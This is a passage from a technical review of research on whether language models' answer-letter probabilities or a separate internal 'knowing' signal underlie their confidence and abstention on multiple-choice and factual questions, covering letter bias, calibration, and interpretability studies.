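The gap in strength between the answer letters predicts correct answers in many tasks, but it is a flawed measure of knowledge because it can change while the model's knowledge stays the same. Reordering the options, moving a space in the prompt, or asking for written reasoning first can all change it. According to the letter-strength account, a model's confidence comes from this gap. That could be true even though the measure is flawed, because the model may have no other measure of its knowledge.

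### Preferences for letters and positions

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. In one test, they moved the right answer to the same position in every question. Llama 30B, an early open model from Meta, scored 53.1% on MMLU with the original order, 68.2% with every right answer at A and 41.2% with every right answer at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest with the right answers at C (74.2%) and lowest at D (60.9%). Models trained on the same data could favour different letters, and adding solved examples to the prompt could change which letter a model favoured.

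Zheng's team ran two tests to separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first option. They first shuffled the letters, so that B might label any option in the list. GPT-3.5's accuracy still varied with the letter of the right answer about as much as before, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points compared with 5.5. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the standard deviation fell to 1.0. They concluded that the bias comes mainly from the letters.

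That conclusion may not hold for every model. Removing the letters also meant scoring the open models differently, by the likelihood of each option's text. Without the letters, the imbalance increased slightly for two Llama 2 models on two of the three benchmarks. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more than the letter on legal questions.

Zheng and colleagues model the bias as a product:

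P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the prior is equivalent to a fixed bonus added to each letter's logit. Suppose A gets a bonus of 1 and the other letters get none. In the liquid metal question, mercury, gallium, lead and tin had logits of 3.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which gave a confidence of 0.74 in mercury. With the bonus, that confidence depends on which option has the letter A:

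| Option labelled A | Letter confidence in mercury |
|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.88 |
| Gallium | 0.58 |
| Lead | 0.67 |
| Tin | 0.69 |

The bonus for A raises confidence when the model picks A and lowers it when the model picks another letter, with the largest drop when A is the second most likely answer. It can therefore change which of two questions the model answers more confidently, which affects AUROC as well as calibration. Temperature scaling can't remove the bonus, because dividing the logits by a constant scales the bonus and the evidence by the same factor.

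A fixed bonus of 1 can change the answer only if the top option leads by less than 1. When Zheng and colleagues estimated each model's prior and divided it out, the answers that changed were mostly low-confidence, and the new answer had usually been among the top two. Their formula almost guarantees this result. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on the formula, because it asked the same questions in two orders. The answer changed more often when the prediction was uncertain, and it mostly moved among the few options the model ranked highest.

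The formula doesn't seem to capture everything. Averaging each model's probabilities over several orders also changed some high-confidence answers, and it picked the lowest-ranked option more often than dividing out the prior did. A modest fixed bonus couldn't cause these changes, so the order probably also affects how the model evaluates the options.

### The components that carry the bias

Researchers have traced some of these preferences to particular parts of a network. *Anchored Answers* (2024) located GPT-2's preference for A in certain attention heads and vectors that the feed-forward layers write. *UniBias* (2024) found feed-forward vectors and attention heads that favour one option regardless of the right answer, much like the single-letter components in Chinchilla.

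In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) studied how accuracy depends on the symbols that label the options. Mistral 7B scored 80.4% on a reading-comprehension test with options labelled A to D, but 54.5% with the Roman numerals i to iv. The passages, questions and options were the same, so the difference must come from the format.

To find the cause of the bias in Llama 2 7B, Yang and colleagues used path patching. They replaced one attention head's output with that head's output on a prompt that differed only in the option symbols, froze the other heads, and measured the change in the correct symbol's logit. Only a few heads had a sizeable effect, almost all of them in layers 15 to 25. At the last token, the two most important heads attended mainly to the option symbols, and one of them attended most to the symbol the model chose. These heads resemble the correct-letter heads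 found in other models, so the same heads may produce both the answer and the bias.

The correction that Yang and colleagues propose assumes that each head's output v is the sum of a bias part and an answer part. They estimate the bias part as the head's average output, v_avg, over many questions with different symbols, and then set

v_new = v + k(v − v_avg)

where k depends on the size of the head's effect. Since v − v_avg is roughly the answer part, the correction leaves the bias in place and magnifies the answer. The table shows Llama 2 7B's accuracy on MMLU, along with the result of deleting the outputs of the 32 heads with the largest effects.

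| Symbols | Original | 32 heads deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–D | 36.5% | 34.5% | 38.1% |
| i–iv | 25.5% | 32.5% | 35.9% |
| 1–4 | 37.6% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| x1–x4 | 39.1% | 36.0% | 39.5% |

With Roman numerals, the original model scored at chance, but deleting the heads raised its accuracy by seven points. The model must therefore have had some information about the right options that wasn't reflected in the numerals it chose, as in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

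Yang and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence. If their correction magnifies whatever each head contributes to the answer, it should widen the gap between the symbols whether the answer is right or wrong. The correction could therefore make a model's letter confidence less reliable even as it improves accuracy.

### The space before the letter

Many models have separate tokens for "D" and for "D" with a space in front. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the natural next token is the letter with its space, but if the prompt already includes the space, the next token has to be the bare letter. Published evaluations use both conventions.

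*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions in 15 models. On MMLU, all 15 were more accurate when the space and the letter formed one token, and the gain was statistically significant in 13. Most of these gains were small, but Qwen 2.5 72B gained over 11% on HellaSwag. ECE fell in 12 of the 15 models on MMLU and rose slightly in the other three. The table gives some of the MMLU results, with ECE in percentage points.

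| Model | Accuracy, bare letter | Accuracy, space with letter | ECE, bare letter | ECE, space with letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3% | 58.0% | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.4% | 57.8% | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The convention also affected which model came first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led when the letter's token didn't include the space before it, and Qwen 2.5 72B led when it did.

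When the space moves, the final vector comes from the position of the space instead of the colon, and the researcher compares different columns of the unembedding matrix. The experiment doesn't show which change matters more. With numerals as labels, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical results either way, because its tokenizer always splits the space from the digit.

This seems consistent with the letter-strength account, which can reasonably refer to the token that the model would normally produce. In training, the model rarely had to predict a bare letter after a separate space, so a researcher who scores the bare letter is measuring an unusual continuation. A study that finds poor calibration in the letters may therefore have measured the wrong token.

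### Adjusting confidence after the choice

Some parts of a network change the prediction's confidence without changing which token is most likely. The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied do this by shrinking all the logits together. In GPT-2 Small, these neurons' output directions span only about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

Lowering confidence in the likeliest token can reduce the training penalty, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose there are two candidates and a neuron lowers the probability of the favourite from 0.99 to 0.90. The penalty rises by about 0.10 if the favourite is right and falls by about 2.30 if it is wrong, so hedging reduces the penalty on average if the favourite is wrong more than about 4% of the time. Stolfo and colleagues observed this kind of hedging when the model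 was predicting the continuation of a repeated passage.

Such a hedge could be a general response to repeated text, more like a temperature than a state of knowing. It isn't evidence of a state of knowing, though one could still act through the same neurons.

Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which move the model's predictions towards or away from how often each token appears in text. When the model was less certain, its predictions tended to be closer to these frequencies. "A" is a very common word, so these neurons might add to its logit when a model is unsure, and the bonus for A would then grow with uncertainty instead of being fixed. This is speculative, since they studied these neurons on ordinary text.

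*Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) looked for similar adjustments before the final layer. It applied the logit lens to each of the 32 layers of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on MMLU questions. Accuracy began to rise around layer 22 and levelled off by about layer 26. Calibration error kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell, although the answers hardly changed. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B showed similar trends. This fits the earlier suspicion that late layers in Chinchilla weaken logits that are too strong.

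Joshi and colleagues then scaled the changes that Phi-2's last three layers make to the residual stream to the same length and averaged them. Adding a small multiple of this average to the stream lowered the calibration error without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other subjects, but the method didn't work on Mistral or Llama 2. The direction overlapped little with the dimensions that entropy neurons use, and removing the smallest components of the unembedding matrix had only minor effects on calibration error. The late correction in Phi-2 therefore seems to depend mostly on something other than entropy neurons.

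This evidence does not establish their conclusion that calibration is a distinct property of the network. If a layer is overconfident on nearly everything, uniformly reducing its confidence, as temperature scaling does, would have the same effect. A rise in AUROC over the last layers would be stronger evidence, because it would mean that those layers add information about which answers are wrong.

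These late adjustments are a problem for the simplest version of the letter-strength account, in which the evidence that determines the answer is also the confidence. If the gap changes after the choice has settled, something other than that evidence affects the gap.

When a model writes its letter and then states its confidence in the same run, the stated confidence can't come directly from the final letter logits or from the entropy neurons' adjustment to them. Later tokens can attend to earlier positions, but they can't access the last feed-forward layer's output there. The confidence could come from the gap between the letters a few layers earlier, which in Phi-2 would be more overconfident, or the model could compare the options again.

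### Letter confidence after written reasoning

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, asked seven models to answer MMLU questions first directly and then after writing out at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning made the models more accurate overall, but it also raised the average probability of the chosen letter on both right and wrong answers. The table gives the ECE for all questions and for those where the model chose the same letter both times.

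| Model | All, direct | All, with reasoning | Same answer, direct | Same answer, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

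The same-answer columns are more informative because accuracy on those questions is the same with and without reasoning, so any change in calibration must come from the probabilities. Calibration got worse in all seven models, by a large amount in the Llama models and a small amount in the OpenAI ones.

Fu and colleagues also found that confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. Part of this could be a ceiling effect. For example, if reasoning raised confidence from 0.95 to 0.99 on right answers and from 0.70 to 0.90 on wrong ones, the increase in probability would be five times as large on the wrong answers, but the increase in log-odds would be larger on the right ones (1.65 compared with 1.35).

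The likely reason for the higher confidence is that the model now predicts the letter from the question and its own reasoning together. The probability of A before any reasoning would be an average over everything the model might write:

P(A | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(A | question, reasoning)

Suppose a model's reasoning concludes that the liquid metal is mercury in 70% of runs and gallium in 30%, and that the model then gives the letter for its written conclusion a probability of 0.98. Its letter confidence will be 0.98 in every run, although mercury's average probability over many runs is only about 0.69. A single run doesn't reveal the uncertainty, which is in which conclusion the model writes. In this case, the letter's probability mostly measures agreement with the text just before it.

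After a model reasons, the probability it gives its chosen letter may still carry some information about correctness. In one example from Fu and colleagues, the model gave a wrong letter a probability of 94% after coherent but mistaken reasoning, compared with over 99% when its reasoning was correct. In another, the question asked which of four options wasn't a symptom of an allergic reaction, and the model wrongly described all four as symptoms. It still chose the right letter, with a probability about 10 percentage points higher than without reasoning. These are only two hand-picked cases, but they suggest that the letter doesn't depend entirely on the written argument.

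Reasoning seems to affect verbal confidence differently from letter confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six models trained to reason at length with similar models that weren't. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings, and its calibration improved as they reasoned. If reasoning improved one model's stated confidence but worsened its letter confidence, the stated confidence probably wouldn't be a readout of the final letter probabilities.

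The two studies don't establish this, because they used different models and tasks. The improvement can also be explained without a hidden state of knowing. Yoon and colleagues attribute it to behaviour such as backtracking and trying other approaches. All of this appears in the written text, so the model could base its stated confidence on the doubts it has already written.

### A biased gap as the model's own confidence

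Researchers can remove some of these distortions. Averaging over option orders reduces the effect of letter preferences. In the liquid metal example, mercury's average probability over the four orders in the table is 0.71, close to the unbiased 0.74. Averaging the logits instead gives exactly 0.74, because each option gets the bonus once. Rescaling with a temperature can correct general overconfidence, including overconfidence caused by reasoning, but it can't recover distinctions lost when letter scores saturate.

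*Bits or permutations?* (2026) found that averaging over four answer orders improved calibration in small models. Compressing the weights of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 4 bits had raised its ECE from 0.18 to 0.33, because accuracy fell while confidence in the chosen letter stayed high. Disagreement between orders was a better sign of trouble in such models than confidence from a single order. These results don't fully support the letter-strength account, because a model that answers once sees only one order, and the averaged score comes from the researcher's procedure rather than the model's own confidence.

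Averaging over option orders also has limits as a measure of knowledge. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* points out that reordering doesn't stop a model from recognising the right option without the question. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), some questions got the same wrong answer in every order. On these questions, average confidence stayed between 0.65 and 0.89 for every method tested, including a probe of the model's internal activations.

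A model can still use a biased gap to judge its answer, just as someone can judge her weight by a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high. Letter preferences, position effects and spacing make letter confidence a less accurate measure of what the model knows, but they count against the letter-strength account only if the model's self-assessment isn't distorted in the same way.

Reordering the options can test the letter-strength account without intervening inside the network. If A has a bonus, moving the chosen option from B to A widens the letter gap without giving the model new facts. The account predicts that the model will then state higher confidence and abstain less often. If neither changes, the model probably bases its self-assessment on something the bonus doesn't affect. A change would be harder to interpret, because reordering can also affect the earlier comparison between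 options, which might influence both the letters and the self-assessment.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports roughly this result. The original model's stated confidence barely changed when the options were reordered, but it was also near 0.9 for almost every answer. On questions where the model's usual answer changed with the order, stated confidence averaged 0.85 even though accuracy was only about 0.44. A score that hardly varies between questions can't show whether it follows the letters, so the test needs a model whose stated confidence covers more of the scale.

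## The case for a separate internal state of knowing

Letter scores rank the options against one another, so one letter scores highest even when the model has no information about the subject. Suppose a question asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, with the options (A) basketball, (B) tennis, (C) golf and (D) chess. A model with no information about him might still give A a probability of 0.74, because basketball is a common way to finish such a sentence. Mercury received the same probability in the liquid metal question, where the model could have known the answer.

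The strongest version of the knowing-state account is that the network represents, separately from the letter scores, whether it knows the answer or is guessing, and can use this to decline a question or report low confidence. This is plausible because recognising a name is easier than recalling a fact about it. Such a signal would also be useful in chat models, which developers train to decline some questions they would otherwise guess at.

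### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features of this kind in Google's Gemma 2 models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models complete facts about each one. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

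They then read the sparse autoencoder features at the last token of each name. To find features for known entities, they took the share of known entities on which a feature was active and subtracted the share of unknown ones. For example, a feature active on 80% of known films and 10% of unknown films would score 0.7 for films. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of entity, so a feature that only worked for films would rank low. The most general features were in the middle layers. One feature for known entities was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and its counterpart for unknown entities was active on "20 Angry Men" and on "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist.

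To test whether these features affect whether the model declines to answer, the researchers steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost all of them. Adding the known-entity feature made it decline slightly less often, and it invented an answer about Wilson Brown. The model also declined far less often after the researchers edited the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction. The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, so the signal seems to have existed before chat training taught the model to decline.

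The features also affected how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads carry facts from the name to the last position, and they attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the name was known, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. In a multiple-choice question, weaker retrieval would presumably also narrow the gap between the scores of the answer letters. Recognition would then influence both the answer and the decision to decline, so it would not be separate from the answer.

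The features had less influence on what the model reported about itself. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favoured "Yes" even for unknown ones. Steering moved the answer in the expected direction, but only slightly when they tried to make the model claim to know an unknown entity.

### A default towards declining

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles similar questions. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without any chat formatting, the model continued with pickleball. When they asked the same thing as a question in a chat, it apologised and didn't name a sport. Their graphs suggest the following mechanism:

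1. Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model tends to decline by default.
2. The tokens of the name activate "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. Features related to sport promote the names of sports, but the push towards an apology is stronger.
4. If the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

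The researchers tested the mechanism by changing the features' activity. They also asked the model for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team, and one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher.

| Name | Usual response | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | "Basketball" | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Batkin | Apology | Activate "known answer" and "known entity" features | A seemingly random sport, including chess |
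| Josh Batson | Apology | Activate "known answer" features | An invented answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | A paper he didn't write | Inhibit "known answer" and "known entity" features | Eventually a refusal |

This is good evidence for part of the knowing-state account, because the push towards declining comes from the chat format and the unfamiliar name, not from a close contest between sports. But the features specific to Jordan, which inhibit declining through the "known answer" features, presumably also lead to "Basketball". So the circuit again seems to have two outputs with a common source.

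The evidence also has gaps. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They chose these examples from their successes, and estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

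### Whether models rely on these features

A strong push along a feature's direction can change behaviour through routes that the model doesn't normally use. Ferrando and colleagues' steering vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vectors they were added to. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) therefore tested the same two Gemma features at naturally occurring values.

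They first reproduced the original effect. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention from 33.0% to 79.0%. They then set the feature at the last token of the entity's name to a high but natural value, near the 95th percentile of its usual activity. Abstention rose by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Setting the feature beyond its natural range at the same token raised abstention by 12.0 points.

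In a second test, Che and Li paired questions about known and unknown entities and swapped only the feature's value between them. "Installing" puts the value from the unknown entity into the question about the known one, and "removing" does the reverse. They divided each swap's effect on abstention by the natural difference in abstention between the two kinds of question, so a score of 1 means the swap produced the full difference. They repeated the test with directions computed as the difference between average activations on known and unknown entities.

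| What they swapped | Effect of installing | Effect of removing |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Difference of averages, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Difference of averages, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

In Gemma, installing the unknown-entity feature raised abstention by only about 3 points, compared with a natural difference of 27.7 points. None of the individual features' four effects was clearly different from zero, although with 148 pairs the test could have missed a modest effect. The averaged directions transferred more of the natural difference. In Llama, installing the direction almost reproduced that difference, but removing it had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. Familiarity therefore seems to influence abstention, but the two published features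 account for little of that influence at the tokens tested.

These results don't overturn the weight-editing experiment, which removed the unknown-entity direction from the whole network, because the extent of removal can greatly change the effect. In Che and Li's control, zeroing a different direction, for refusing instructions, lowered refusals by 5 points when they did it at a single token and by 45 points when they did it at every layer and position.

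A signal can also be easy to detect without being useful for steering. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a linear direction perfectly separated fake entities from real ones from layer 5 on, but steering along it barely changed behaviour and could make fabrication worse. The direction that did produce refusals detected fake entities only weakly. This gap between detection and control appeared in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and it existed before instruction tuning. Perfect separation at such an early layer might partly reflect odd combinations of tokens in the fake names rather than a judgement about what the model knows.

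### Recognising a name and knowing the answer

Even a reliable recognition signal would show only that the model has information about a person or thing, and that information may not include the answer. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) found that linear classifiers can predict from a model's activations whether an entity occurred in the model's pretraining data. A name can occur there many times without the fact needed to answer a question.

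In the Karpathy example, the model appears to have recognized the name without knowing the answer. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features that were active for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. They inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model named a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he didn't write. Suppressing the "known" features eventually led to a refusal, so recognition of his name seems to have contributed to the error. The label "known answer" is therefore misleading in this case.

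Ferrando and colleagues' definition has the same limitation. A film counts as known if the model gets two facts about it right, even if it gets all the others wrong. The signal at the name also can't depend on any part of the question that comes after the name.

Newer models also sometimes claim to recognise people without knowing the relevant facts. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the right age for 97% of the public figures it claimed to recognise, but the right country of residence for 87%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14–20% of invented names. These results reflect the models' stated judgements, and their internal features could be more accurate.

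Che and Li tested the link between recognition and recall by asking about the same entity under a common name ("Battlefield Play4Free") or a rare alias ("BFP4F"). Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole vector from the common name into the prompt with the alias recovered nearly all of this gain (10.6 points), but copying only the known-entity feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The vector at the name therefore contains something other than this feature that helps the model recall facts.

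A different feature is the best candidate in this work for a state of knowing the answer. Ferrando and colleagues searched activations from after the question but before the answer for features that predict errors on particular questions, excluding questions the model declined to answer. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, the best feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responds to undisclosed or unknown information, such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation.

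Like P(IK), this signal is about the whole question and is present before the model answers. But Ferrando and colleagues don't compare it with the probabilities of the possible answers. A feature that activated whenever the most likely answers had similar probabilities would also predict errors, which would fit the letter-strength account.

### A confidence signal stored after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues studied verbal confidence by looking at what happens after the model has answered. They used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and TriviaQA, whose trivia questions take free-text answers. The model first answered each question. In a second run, the prompt contained the question, the answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence in ten classes and finally "Confidence:". The model got 77% of the questions right, and its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with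 an AUROC of 0.71.

The model might work out its confidence only at the final colon, when it has to give a rating, or it might store it earlier. The vector at the line break after the answer can help distinguish these possibilities because it contains nothing from the rating instructions, which come later in the prompt. If the model computes confidence only when asked for a rating, that vector shouldn't contain a confidence signal that later affects the rating.

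#### The interventions

The steering vector was made from 25 questions that the model rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it rated "No chance". The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Before patching, the answer's tokens were damaged, which reduced stated confidence to the lowest class. "Noising" means replacing a single vector with an average. The swaps used the same-confidence control described earlier.

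| Position | Steering | Patching | Noising | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | No effect | No recovery | No effect | Not reported |
| Line break after the answer | Largest effect in layers 21–25 | 24% recovery at layer 25 | Partial disruption, peak at layer 25 | Rating moves towards the donor's, peak at layer 26 |
| Next token (control) | No effect | No recovery | No effect | No effect |
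| Final colon | Largest effect in layers 30–35 | Nearly full recovery after layer 30 | Partial disruption after layer 30 | Same shift in later layers |

The order of the layers suggests that the confidence signal forms at the line break and then moves to the final colon. Nearly full recovery at the final colon is expected, because the model produces its rating there. The effect at the line break is more informative, especially since the same changes at the next token had no effect.

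These experiments mostly avoid the problem that Che and Li found with the entity features. A swap uses a vector from a real question, and the weaker steering kept activations within their natural range. The stronger steering produced vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994 to the originals, while naturally occurring pairs usually have a similarity of at least 0.998. Kumaran and colleagues describe all the interventions as within the natural range, but their figures don't support this for the stronger steering.

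#### The route from answer to rating

The researchers next blocked attention between positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings, with the largest effect in layers 30–36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer in layers 22–28 changed about 20%. So the information seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and from there to the rating.

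Blocking the direct path from the line break to the final colon had no effect with the original prompt, probably because the information could travel through the more than one hundred instruction tokens in between. Half of the ratings changed when no later token could attend to the last token of the answer, but only 20% changed when the line break alone could still attend to it. The line break is therefore an important relay but not the only one.

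In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, the signal forms before the model reaches the request for a rating, but in a context that may already suggest a review. The run in which the model wrote its answers began with confidence instructions. The interventions took place in a second run, which began by telling the model that it would see an answer it had given earlier. The experiments therefore support a slightly weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the model evaluates its answer automatically while producing it.

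#### More than the answer's probability

The probes provide the strongest evidence for a second signal. Six summary statistics of the answer tokens' log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the layer 40 activations at the line break explained another 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this result, along with the lack of effects at the colon before the answer, as evidence that stated confidence comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

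However, the extra 38% is variation in the model's confidence ratings, not in whether its answers are right. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the model's own ratings. Some of the additional information at the line break could therefore be a tendency to give higher ratings to certain topics or kinds of answer. Showing that the state encodes knowledge would require finding that it improves predictions of correctness after accounting for the log-probabilities.

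The log-probabilities also came from the first run and the activations from the second. The model's ratings of the same answers in the two runs correlated at only 0.63, so part of the 38% may reflect differences between the runs. Free text makes the comparison harder because an answer's probability is split among its different wordings.

The null result at the colon before the answer counts against a direct readout of the old scores, but not against the model repeating the same comparison. In the second run, the answer is already in the prompt, so the model could judge how likely it is from the answer's own tokens, without using the vector that comes before them.

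The main findings extended beyond one model. Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results, though steering had weaker effects. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers, patching and swapping at the line break worked, but noising there had no effect. Probes found much of the same information near the end of the written reasoning, and that information probably served as a backup.

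### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar study a signal that exists before the model answers. They used Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In separate prompts, they asked each model to solve a problem, rate its chance of solving it, or do both.

For the first prompt, they estimated the model's accuracy on each question from 50 sampled answers, then trained a linear probe to predict that accuracy from the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, although the prompt didn't mention confidence. They trained only the probe, so the information was already in the network. Like P(IK), though, it might partly reflect which questions are hard for everybody.

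A second probe predicted stated confidence. Its direction was nearly orthogonal to the accuracy probe's, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that a model has good information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

#### What orthogonal directions mean

Orthogonal probe directions can carry related information. Suppose two numbers in the activation vector are always equal. The accuracy probe could use only the first, with weights (1, 0), and the confidence probe only the second, with weights (0, 1). The two directions are at right angles, but the probes always give the same output. We would also expect a cosine near zero by chance, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016.

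Miao and Ungar anticipated this problem and compared a group of ten directions for confidence with a group of ten for accuracy. The two groups were about as far apart as random ones. Removing the accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its R². Removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72–96%, depending on the layer. The highest correlation between combinations of directions from the two groups was 0.40. The two kinds of information therefore seem largely separate in Qwen, but "orthogonal" overstates the separation.

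The relation also depends on the prompt and on how the researchers compute the directions. When they used differences between average activations instead of probes, the cosine similarity was as high as +0.26 for the rating-only prompt and as low as −0.63 for the prompt that requested both a rating and a solution. They call the second result "reasoning contamination", but that prompt requests the rating first, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The reversal might have been caused by the upcoming need to solve the problem or by some other difference between the prompts.

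#### Steering the report

Stated confidence was easy to steer. On MMLU, Llama's average confidence rating was 48.5 out of 100 without steering and ranged from 18.9 to 88.3 as the researchers varied the steering strength. Steering vectors made from mathematics problems also worked on trivia, and vectors from base models worked on their chat versions.

This doesn't show that the steering vector represents a judgement about knowledge, because the vector may mostly represent how confident the model has been told to sound. Miao and Ungar made the vector by giving the model the same question with different instructions, some telling it to be extremely uncertain and others encouraging it to trust its reasoning. They kept the question the same to control for its difficulty, but this also kept the model's knowledge the same.

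They then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer the rating on each question. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, this reduced the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. The probe's estimate is therefore useful to a developer, but the researchers moved the information from the probe to the rating themselves, so the result doesn't show that the models can do this unaided.

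Miao and Ungar's study and Kumaran and colleagues' study support different parts of the knowing-state account, but neither found a single signal that meets all its requirements. Miao and Ungar found a signal of accuracy that the model mostly doesn't use in its reports. Kumaran and colleagues found a signal that the model does use in its reports, but didn't show that it tracks accuracy better than the answer's probability does. The two signals may well be different, because one exists before the model answers and the other evaluates a particular answer. The models also differ in size.

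### From open answers to option letters

Most of this evidence comes from open-ended questions, where a model can naturally decline to answer or make something up. The features for known and unknown names should still be active when a multiple-choice question contains those names, but their effects could be different. If only one of four options is a familiar name, recognition might raise the probability of that option's letter. The signal would then be part of the comparison between the options. In Claude's circuit, the "can't answer" features promote an apology, and Lindsey and colleagues didn't test whether those features would promote a letter that means "I don't know".

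Kumaran and colleagues ran the closest test on multiple-choice questions when they repeated the patching, noising and swap experiments on MMLU. The line break after the answer again affected stated confidence more than the next token did. But the swaps mainly raised low ratings and had little clear effect on high ones. The researchers suggest this is because the model rated most of its answers highly, but that doesn't fully explain the result, since high ratings have plenty of room to fall.

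A signal at that line break also can't have influenced the letter, because the model had already chosen it. The signal could be what Fleming and Daw call a postdecisional evaluation, and it could help the model withdraw or revise an answer. But it can't explain why a model abstains instead of answering. That decision has to depend on information available by the last token before the answer, such as Ferrando and colleagues' error-predicting feature or the accuracy signal that Miao and Ungar decoded.

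The signal after the answer could still come from the earlier comparison between the answer letters. Wong and colleagues found scores at the line breaks after each option, and these remain available to later tokens. When the model processes its own answer "B", it could retrieve option B's lead over the other options and store that as its confidence. Such a signal would predict stated confidence well and pass all the controls that Kumaran and colleagues used on MMLU, even though it contained only the comparison between the options.

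None of these studies compared the proposed knowing state with the letter logits on the same multiple-choice questions. The six log-probability summaries are a poor substitute for the letter logits, because a single letter has no alternative wordings and its logit may explain much more than 10% of the variation in stated confidence. A researcher could run the discriminating experiment described earlier by pairing questions about real and invented people that produce nearly the same four letter logits, then swapping the familiarity signal within each pair.

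## Which signal decides whether a model answers or abstains

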